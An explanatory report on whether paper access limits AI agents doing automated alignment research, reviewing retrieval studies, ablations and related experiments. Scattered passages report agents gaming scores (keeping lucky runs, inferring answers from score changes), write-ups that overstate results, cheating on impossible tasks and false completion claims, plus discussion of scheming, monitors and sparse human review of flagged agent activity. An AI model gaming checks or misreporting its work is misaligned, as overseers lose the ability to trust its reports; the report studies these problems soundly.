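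GPT-5.4 improved from 18% to 70% when it could look papers up instead of relying on memory. This gain doesn't measure the effect of paywalls, since every source paper was free. Paywalls probably also matter little in the tasks with the two lowest recall figures in the table. The newer agents in *TaxoBench* raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, and a larger share of those papers were irrelevant.

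### Full text compared with abstracts

The clearest evidence that full text helps comes from the amoeba study. Wang and colleagues took short claims from a gene database, each with a citation, and tested whether a search system could find the cited article. A language model sorted the claims into three groups by how well the article's abstract supported them. For the 350 claims whose abstracts lacked the evidence, adding full text raised the share of cited articles found in the top 1,000 candidates from 78% to 97%. Where the abstract did support the claim, the system found about 99% without full text. Across all three groups, this works out to a rise from about 95% to 99%.

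Few agents look at 1,000 candidates, so the order matters more. Wang and colleagues scored each search 1 if the right article came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, with 0 if it ranked below tenth. Full text raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.39 when the abstract lacked the evidence, but only from 0.80 to 0.84 when the abstract contained all the details. For claims with inadequate abstracts, full text improved the ranking in 47% of cases and worsened it in 8%, perhaps because longer texts offer more chances for a misleading match.

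The AstaBench results also suggest that full text helps agents find papers. On the 85 LitQA2 questions with full text, Paper Finder found about 92% of the source papers. It found 70% across all 199 questions, which implies that it found about 54% of the 114 papers for which it had only an abstract. This comparison is rough, because papers with free full text may also be easier to find for other reasons, such as having more citations.

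Kim and colleagues found almost no benefit from full text in computer science. They let an agent based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, read the introduction, methods, bibliography or more of the whole paper before deciding which papers could help a project. None of these changed the share of helpful papers in its top 20 by more than four percentage points. But the agent still searched only abstracts, and about half of the helpful papers never appeared in its searches, so reading more text couldn't help it choose them. The agent also saw at most 12,000 characters at a time, about 41% of a typical paper's body, so it may have missed some useful passages.

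*Chain of Retrieval* (2025), by contrast, used full text in the search itself. Matching keywords across whole papers instead of abstracts raised recall in the top 200 results by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test.

More text also takes more compute to process. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarises what each human gene does. Switching from abstracts to full papers gave 16% more findings for 76 genes but used about 15 times as many tokens in the reading stage. An AI judge preferred the full-text summary in 20 cases and the abstract-based one in 24, and rated the other 33 as ties. The judge may have missed the value of some extra details, but they apparently made little difference to a general summary.

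The value of full text may depend on the question, which would explain these results. The amoeba claims and LitQA2 questions depend on specific facts, while a gene summary or a search for inspiration depends more on a paper's main idea. An AAR could therefore choose candidate papers from their abstracts and open the full text of only those it plans to use, such as Wei and colleagues' paper on sycophancy.

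### The same agents with and without subscriptions

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of paywalls. It started from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review had found 102 articles that use the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, searched for these articles twice with the same prompt, once with a university login and once without.

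| Agent | Found without login | Found with login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

Most of the gain came from Wiley journals. Codex found 21 of the 62 articles on Wiley's platform without the login and 53 with it.

The test probably overstates the effect of paywalls on an ordinary search. The agents had to find an exact phrase, and 84 of the 102 articles mention it only in passing, often deep in the text. A subscription database that searches only titles, abstracts and keywords returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. Someone writing a review could do without most of the passing mentions.

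Besides opening paywalls, logging in gave the agents access to subscription databases and got them past websites that had blocked them as bots. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before logging in. Codex got in and found eight. Al Kalbani and colleagues could not separate the effect of subscriptions from that of bot blocks. They also ran each search only once, but gains of 40 articles for one agent and 64 for the other are probably too large to be due to chance.

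### Errors that remain when an agent has the papers

Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three AI tools PDFs of all 102 articles. The tools correctly identified the 18 that discuss the weather pattern in depth. But Claude Code also put 40% of the 84 passing mentions in that group, Google's NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. The tools were much worse at judging what a mention meant for the article's argument than at copying text accurately. Every quotation in Claude Code's and Codex's databases matched the article word for word. An AAR could make the same mistake by treating a paper that mentions sycophancy once as evidence about how to reduce it.

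The tools then wrote reviews of the articles. One tool wrote that there was "absolute consensus" on a point where the articles didn't justify it, although the prompt had forbidden this. One tool also repeated an error from the literature: several articles describe the plume as moist air, but the original definition says it is dry air above a moist layer. Two meteorologists, who didn't know which tool had written which review, rated the reviews higher for accuracy than for insight.

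Searching seems to prevent most invented references. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite earlier work by Tang and colleagues in which at most 52% of the references that language models generated matched a real article. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran five scored searches in 2026, and every article the tools listed exists. A sixth search, which they excluded because it used the published answers, listed one article that doesn't exist. Tools also gave real articles the wrong titles and attributed a referee's comment to the reviewed article's authors.

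Checking that a reference exists won't catch cases where it doesn't support the claim. In an earlier study, about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support from its sources. The rate may be lower for newer models.

Models also favour popular and older papers over recent work on narrow topics, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 032*. The evidence comes from *Citing Less Critically*, in which six models had to fill in missing citations in 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences. Papers from the main conferences in this field are free to read, so paywalls can't explain much of the preference. This preference could make agents overlook new alignment methods that few people have cited yet.

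### Do open papers lead to skewed reviews?

Wingfield and Wingfield (2025), in *The hidden cost of open access*, argue that AI tools rely so heavily on open-access papers that they give a distorted picture of what researchers know. IntuitionLabs quotes their warning that what people regard as important "increasingly depends on accessibility rather than merit." *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about books and older papers, which are less often online. Zheng and Zhan (2026) connect the reliability of these tools to the large collections of literature behind them. These are reasonable arguments about how skew could arise, but Wingfield and Wingfield's article is a commentary, and none of these sources measures how much the skew changes the reviews.

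Some measurements show that language models disproportionately cite open-access papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that 77% to 92% of their verified citations were to open-access works, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature overall. The models that invented the fewest references had the highest share of open-access citations. Models may cite open-access papers more because they learn more about papers that are free online. But they also tended to cite highly cited papers, and if those are more often open access, popularity could explain part of the gap.

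The weather study is better evidence that limited access causes some of the skew. Without the login, Codex found 28% of the articles from before 2000 and 59% of those from 2020 onward. With it, the shares were 72% and 74%, so the bias towards recent work almost disappeared. Claude Code's bias remained large even with the login, at 39% and 93%.

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* cites a study by Lau and Golder in which AI tools found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for traditional searches, and attributes the gap to the tools' reliance on open-access papers. But the traditional searches also used different databases and methods, so paywalls may explain only part of the gap.

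There is good evidence that open-only tools miss papers, and some evidence that the missing papers are older. None of these studies tests whether adding the missing papers would change a review's conclusions. Researchers could test this by having the same agent write two reviews, one from the open papers and one from the full set, and asking experts who don't know which is which to compare the findings.

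### How far the results apply to alignment

None of these tests focuses on alignment research, and most of the evidence that full text helps comes from biology. The large gains from a university login are unlikely to carry over to most alignment projects, because they came mainly from one commercial publisher's papers, while most alignment papers are on arXiv or conference websites. They could carry over to a project on trust in chatbots that relies on psychology journals. Websites that block bots could affect either kind of project.

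The full text of AI research is not always easy to get. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI systems, could attempt full-text extraction for only 26% of 18,574 papers, though a missing PDF doesn't always mean a paywall. The audit used OpenAlex, which includes journals from many fields. An agent looking for evaluations of medical chatbots may run into more closed papers than one looking for training methods.

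Full text probably helps agents find specific facts in alignment too, since a setting such as Irpan and colleagues' penalty weight is the same kind of detail as a fact about one gene. Alignment researchers can often get such details for free, so an agent's access to them depends mainly on whether its software indexes and reads the whole paper.

Biologists maintain databases of alternative gene names, which Wang and colleagues used to improve their searches. Alignment researchers have no comparable list of their field's changing terms, and many forum posts have no abstract to search. Full-text search may therefore help an agent more in alignment than the computer science results suggest, but nobody seems to have measured this.

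## Experiments on alignment agents with and without the literature

Only one published experiment seems to have taken the literature away from a team of AARs and measured how their results changed. The AARs did better with a literature review than without one, but each version ran only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Other studies suggest that agents can make good progress on a well-known problem without looking anything up, and that they often struggle to get a new method working even with the paper that describes it.

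### The August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks can measure. For each, they picked a small open model with two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

Work on each problem began with a literature review. Four librarian agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, divided the reading. One covered general methods of safety training, and another covered methods for the specific problem. A third looked at why the problem arises and how researchers measure it, and the fourth looked for recent work in neighbouring areas. They collected their reproduction guides in a shared survey.

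Five AARs, running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and the team's leaderboard, searched the web again, ranked a few possible methods and wrote up its first choice. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the AAR trained the small model and submitted it for scoring. The AARs posted their results and code on a shared forum so they could build on each other's work.

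The safety gap is the difference between the untrained model's benchmark score and a perfect one, and a method's score is the share of that gap it closes. Suppose a model resists a user's wrong opinion 40% of the time before training and 55% afterwards. The method has closed 15 of the 60 missing points, or 25% of the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together, so a method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall.

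| Problem | Share of the safety gap that the best method closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception (saying something it knows to be false) | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
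| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (making claims that a given source doesn't support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held up in almost every test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behavior in another.

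The training made all ten models worse at following precise instructions. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten models got worse by chance.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven. On sycophancy, for example, it closed 26% of the gap, compared with 12% for the best human idea. The comparison favours the AARs, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the AARs' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

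Starting the AARs from a human idea didn't help either. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal scored about the same as 30 that didn't. Both groups read the same literature, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of reading it.

In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

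### Taking the literature away

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time. They repeated the sycophancy work with four different set-ups and compared the best score among the first 150 methods. Chen and colleagues report these results:

| Internet | Literature review | Results forum | Share of the safety gap closed |
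|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| No | Yes, saved from before the run | Yes | 29.4% |

The best estimate of the review's value comes from the two teams without internet access. The team with a saved review closed 29.4% of the gap, 8.7 points more than the 20.7% closed by the team without one. But the team with both internet access and the review closed only 23.3%, 2.6 points more than the team with neither.

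The team with a saved review and no internet did best, which is odd. Internet access might do some harm, for example if AARs waste time on fruitless searches, but chance is a simpler explanation. If chance can make a team with less access score 6.1 points higher, it can also produce an 8.7-point gap in favour of the review. Chen and colleagues say that scores varied more between repeats of the same set-up than between different set-ups, and they call the results suggestive.

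The scoring method makes large swings in the combined score more likely. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third. If the two higher shares stay the same, raising the third from 4% to 11% lifts the combined score from 20.7% to 29.4%. On a 200-question test where the untrained model gets half right, raising the third share that much takes only seven more correct answers.

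The ablation also can't show whether AARs could have found the same material on their own, because no team had internet access without a review. The AARs made less progress on sycophancy than on the other nine problems, so the review might matter more or less for those.

### How many runs a clear answer would take

A standard formula gives the number of runs that each set-up needs:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

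Here δ is the true difference between two set-ups, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of the same set-up. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Chen and colleagues don't give a figure for σ. If it is 10 points, detecting a difference of 8.7 points takes 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 75.7, or about 21 runs per set-up. This number depends heavily on the assumed σ and on the size of the difference to be detected.

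| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per set-up to detect 8.7 points | Runs per set-up to detect 2.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 58 |
| 10 points | 21 | 232 |
| 15 points | 47 | 522 |

An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs $960. Two set-ups with 21 runs each would cost about $40,000, plus computing time for training the small models. Anthropic could easily afford this, since Chen and colleagues ran 60 teams to test whether human ideas help. Detecting a difference of 2.6 points would cost about $450,000.

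Testing the effect of paywalls this way would be even harder. The librarians built the review from what they found on the web, and nearly everything the study cites is free to read. Adding the few relevant paywalled papers would probably change the results much less than removing the whole review, and a smaller difference takes more runs to detect.

### What the agents knew without reading

The AARs with neither internet nor review still had their knowledge from training, which very likely included well-known methods such as Wei and colleagues' remedy for sycophancy. The ablation therefore compares reading about these methods with recalling them from training.

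Another set of runs gives an idea of which knowledge mattered. Chen and colleagues limited some AARs to plain supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. After 150 methods, the best scores were 2.9% for AARs that could create their own examples and 6.0% for those that had to use public datasets unchanged.

Other AARs, which could create their own examples and use self-distillation (training the model to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself), reached 16.5%. AARs without these restrictions reached 23.3%, and most of their methods added activation steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from a sycophantic pattern. These are again single runs, but the gap between 2.9% and 23.3% is much larger than any gap in the literature ablation.

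Researchers had already published work on self-distillation and activation steering. Knowing about such techniques seems to matter a lot, but a capable model may not need to look them up.

### The weak-to-strong study

An earlier Anthropic study shows how far AARs can get with little or no reading. It concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

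*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defines the usual score, the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine automated alignment researchers (AARs) running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best score was 0.23. The AARs reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

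The AARs had code for training models, a tool for submitting results, and ways to share findings and code. Wen and colleagues don't list web or paper search among the tools, so the AARs probably relied on what they had learned in training. One of their better methods, which scored 0.93, used an existing technique for finding a pattern in a model's activations that tracks whether a statement is true. That technique was not among the four earlier methods, so the AARs most likely knew it from training.

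People also gave the AARs part of the literature in a very convenient form, as working code for the earlier methods. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing research directions as people's only meaningful role in this research. That seems to undervalue the work of turning papers into working code, which an AAR given only the papers would have to do itself.

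The score of 0.97 probably exaggerates how useful the methods are. The AARs could submit results as often as they liked, and some kept the luckiest of many training runs or worked out the correct answers from changes in their score. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They had no comparison group with access to papers, so they couldn't rule out that the literature would have helped the AARs find methods that transfer better.

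A side result from Wen and colleagues bears on how to give agents papers. They tried three ways for AARs to see each other's findings: a keyword search, a search tool run by another agent, and a full copy of all the findings on each AAR's own machine. The full copy worked best. AARs could browse it and come across useful findings by accident, whereas with the search tools they found only what they thought to ask for.

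If the same is true of papers, a folder of full texts may help an AAR more than a connector that returns a few matching passages. But this result comes from early development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale, and the AARs were sharing short findings, not long papers.

### Why the agents kept choosing the same methods

Better access to papers helps only if agents use what they find, and AARs tend to settle on one approach. In the August study, 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on Wei and colleagues' work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

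Chen and colleagues attribute this crowding to the dominant literature on each problem. That is probably part of the reason, but reading papers during the run can't be the whole explanation. In the weak-to-strong study, AARs without assigned directions also crowded into a few approaches, although they apparently had no way to search for papers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) lists a bias towards defaults from training data among the common failures of research agents. The shared leaderboard may add to the effect by encouraging AARs to copy whatever is winning.

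Cutting off the internet doesn't seem to make agents much more original. The AI company Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had focused too much on existing work, so it ran new experiments without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

Giving AARs more varied ideas at the start has little lasting effect. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each: teams with no human idea, teams with a single shared idea, and teams with five different ideas, one for each AAR. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

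By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had narrowed to a diversity of about 0.4 bits, on a scale from 0 to 3. A team with 92% of its methods in one family and 8% in another would have that score. An AAR that reads an unusual paper might likewise try the paper's method once and then return to the family it uses most.

Settling on one approach isn't always a mistake, since it may be the one that works. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, AARs switched from supervised training to preference optimization when the latter scored better. People also settle on similar approaches. For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method were both versions of consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues had already tested on the same small model.

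Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the AARs to be more original. A judge model searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature. The AARs could train only on proposals that scored above 60 out of 100.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method with the filter | 64 | 66 |
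| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Better | About the same |
| Behavior in Petri conversations with the filter | Worse | Much better |

On sycophancy, the more novel method did well on the benchmarks but was only slightly better than the untrained model in open-ended conversations. The results suggest that AARs can find good methods outside the dominant approach when pushed to look for them. But the results are mixed and come from one run per problem, so they don't show that more originality leads to safer models.

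### A method the models had never seen

The problems in both Anthropic studies have a literature that the models could have learned in training. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI describe a test of whether AI agents could match a more recent discovery without having seen it. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

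Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI then tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training, and also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain |
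| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | The paper's text | Below the original paper's score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably learned it in training | Highest score of the models, but below the original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably learned it in training | Below the original |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is adjusted because its technique made training much slower. Without that adjustment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Both Sol and Fable 5 also reran nearly identical training runs to get lucky scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

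Knowing about SDPO may have helped GPT-6 Astra do better than Sol. Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO and searched the starting code for the name, which is some direct evidence for this. But Astra is also a newer and more capable model, and may write better code, plan its experiments better and know about other recent papers. The test involved a single method, so it can't separate the value of knowing about SDPO from these other advantages.

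Claude Fable 5.1 knew about SDPO and tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. An agent in that position has already found the right idea, so another paper would help only if it explained what had gone wrong.

The fairest comparison is between Fable 5 with and without the paper, because the model is the same. Even with the paper, Fable 5 fell short of the original result. The paper may still have helped, since Fable 5 made no real progress without it. Based on the tests of models that knew the method, Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, along with coming up with them.

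SDPO is a general training method, so the results may not carry over exactly to alignment work, but an AAR faces much the same task when it turns a paper on sycophancy into a working training run. Researchers could adapt Epoch AI's test to measure how much a paywall hinders agents. They would choose an alignment method published after a model's training ended, then give some agents nothing, some the paper's abstract and some the full text. Most paywalled papers have free abstracts, so the paywall's effect would be the difference in performance between the agents with the abstract and those with the full text.

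## How access compares with other limits on automated alignment research

For most alignment projects, lack of access to papers is probably a smaller problem than agents' weak research judgement and the difficulty of checking their work. Outsiders may also lose more from AI companies not publishing some of their research than from paywalls, though nobody has measured how much goes unpublished.

### How much time better access could save

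The possible gain from better access depends on how much time a project loses to missing papers. This includes time spent looking for copies, waiting for permission, and running experiments that a missing paper would have shown to be pointless. If these losses take up a share s of the project's time, removing them speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

The table applies this formula to a 20-day project. Both values of s are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the share for alignment research.

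| Share of time lost to missing papers | Largest possible speed-up | New length of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 19 days |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 14 days |

The real gain would be somewhat smaller, since an agent would still have to read the papers it obtained. The formula also covers only time, not the quality of the results.

Projects that train small open models and score them on public benchmarks probably lose 5% or less to paywalls. Every work that Chen and colleagues cited in their August 2026 study has a free version, so their automated alignment researchers (AARs) may have lost almost nothing.

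A loss of 30% is more plausible for an independent researcher writing a safety case without any subscriptions. The researcher might need paywalled engineering journals and technical standards, and finding copies and arranging licences could take six of the 20 days.

Research on how people and AI systems work together may fall somewhere in between. The field can borrow from decades of work on human teams in social and organizational psychology. But *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on the field most often named a lack of theory about human-AI interaction as a barrier. They also had trouble connecting their research to real-world settings and lacked shared ways to evaluate it. Free access to psychology journals would help researchers adapt older theories, but they would still have to develop the missing theory of human-AI interaction.

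### Waiting for people

The same formula gives a much higher limit on the speedup from removing the time that agents spend waiting for people. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Removing all of that waiting would make the sessions up to five times faster. Projects would gain less, because people often leave one session open while they work on another. The 80% figure also isn't specific to alignment research.

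People have even less time to check what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

A company could cut the waiting by letting agents approve more of each other's work. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could then influence the training of its successors and sabotage the tests meant to catch it. Some of the delay is therefore a safeguard. Better access to papers would help less, but it doesn't require people to give up control.

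*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML conference, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful automation depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the idea that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. Some researchers and forecasters have used that idea to predict that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of six to twelve months.

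Its abstract doesn't list access to information among those barriers. Journal licences could reasonably count as one, since a university or company has to negotiate them. But an institution also needs people who can direct the agents and judge their results, and those people are probably harder to get than a licence.

### Work that is hard to check

Even with enough reviewers, people may not be able to tell whether an agent's research is right. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus, are still easy to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

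Deciding whether a new AI system is safe involves several of these tasks. Researchers can't test a powerful system by deploying it where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much that evidence reveals about the new system.

Researchers also have to combine results that may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers that all suggest a system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). For illustration, suppose researchers start with a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the ten results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption, they may be no stronger evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance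 at 33%.

Human researchers make this kind of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be harder to spot in AI-written research. Training agents to win human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents built on the same model are likely to share blind spots. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

In other sciences, later experiments often expose earlier mistakes. Physicists, for example, eventually abandoned the aether, the substance they once thought carried light waves. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds it.

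More papers wouldn't solve this problem, and more related results could make it worse. Published methods for combining uncertain evidence could help, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing them from forecasting and safety engineering. Many safety engineering papers are behind paywalls, but the one they cite on mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other is a free preprint.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about experimental work because much of it resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. That reasoning applies to most of what automated alignment researchers have done so far, but not to the conceptual questions behind a safety assessment. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

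Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on argument, with limited data. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. But they also say people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a more direct test, which would give safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them it was faulty and count how many flaws they found. Its author hasn't run the test and now thinks most of the plan wouldn't work as written.

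### Two research questions that agents couldn't answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no score to aim for. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS conference submissions to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any other conference paper.

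One question, which bears directly on alignment, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to detect that a model which makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, separate credit for computing, and full use of the open web.

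The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. The original authors rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

Reading was one of the agents' strengths. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them quickly. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

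The finished papers cited fewer references than the originals, with 16 against 52 for the personality question and 36 against 69 for the other. Paywalls probably weren't the cause, because the agents could search the web and most machine-learning papers are free. More likely, the agents made shallow use of what they found. On the second question, the human reviewer complained that the agent had mostly repeated earlier work, and the agent's own AI reviewer made a similar criticism.

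Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. But their evidence covers only two questions. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Newer models may do better, since even turning on step-by-step reasoning improved the literature reviews and the writing.

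Researchers could test the effect of access directly by giving a second group of agents the full text of everything the original authors cited. If reviewers still rejected those agents' papers for the same reasons, missing literature would be a poor explanation for the failures.

### Computing power and access to models

Computing power didn't seem to be the main limit in the study by Kirgis and colleagues either. Both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with little left for large experiments or writing. The original training runs took far more computing time than the agents had, so computing power might have mattered more if the agents had designed better experiments.

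Access to the literature could become a bigger limit as agents improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that if AI researchers become as capable as human ones, adding computing power will increase research output. OpenAI's research organisation already uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

Experiments need both agents to run them and computing power. A commenter on the forum post *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* points out that alignment research will need more and more computing power if researchers have to experiment on the most advanced systems. The AARs in Chen and colleagues' study mostly avoided this need by training small models.

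Researchers outside the big companies may also lack access to the best models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, but dropped the policy after researchers and developers objected (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic then began openly routing requests for help with training frontier language models to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their study because of its limits on AI research. An AAR that trains models to behave better could trigger a similar filter.

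The gap in model access between AI companies and outside researchers may grow. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. If the companies did this, outside alignment researchers would have weaker agents and couldn't study the systems that pose the greatest risk, even with free access to journals.

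### Research that companies don't publish

AI companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished. Open access doesn't make this work available, and an outside agent may never learn that it exists.

*On closed door AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong, gathers accounts from current and former staff. A former OpenAI policy researcher said getting approval to publish had become harder, especially for work that described a problem without a solution. Another former OpenAI employee said the company's now-disbanded Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers said their company's policy favours publishing safety work, but that teams weigh its usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

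Google DeepMind's restrictions are better documented. Seven current and former scientists there told the Financial Times that the company had made publishing harder to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The newspaper also reported that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

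The company also reportedly held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These rules apply to AI research in general, so they don't show how many alignment papers the company delayed.

Companies have also published safety test results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google said it had tested the model before release, so at least some results already existed. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that OpenAI published the equivalent document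 for its Deep Research model weeks late.

A six-month embargo matters more when agents do the research. The AAR teams in the August 2026 study each worked for up to 48 hours, so one team could complete about 90 runs of that length back to back before the embargo ended. It might spend many of them rediscovering the withheld method, though some of that work would still be useful as an independent check. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which helps people who know each other but not an agent that searches the web.

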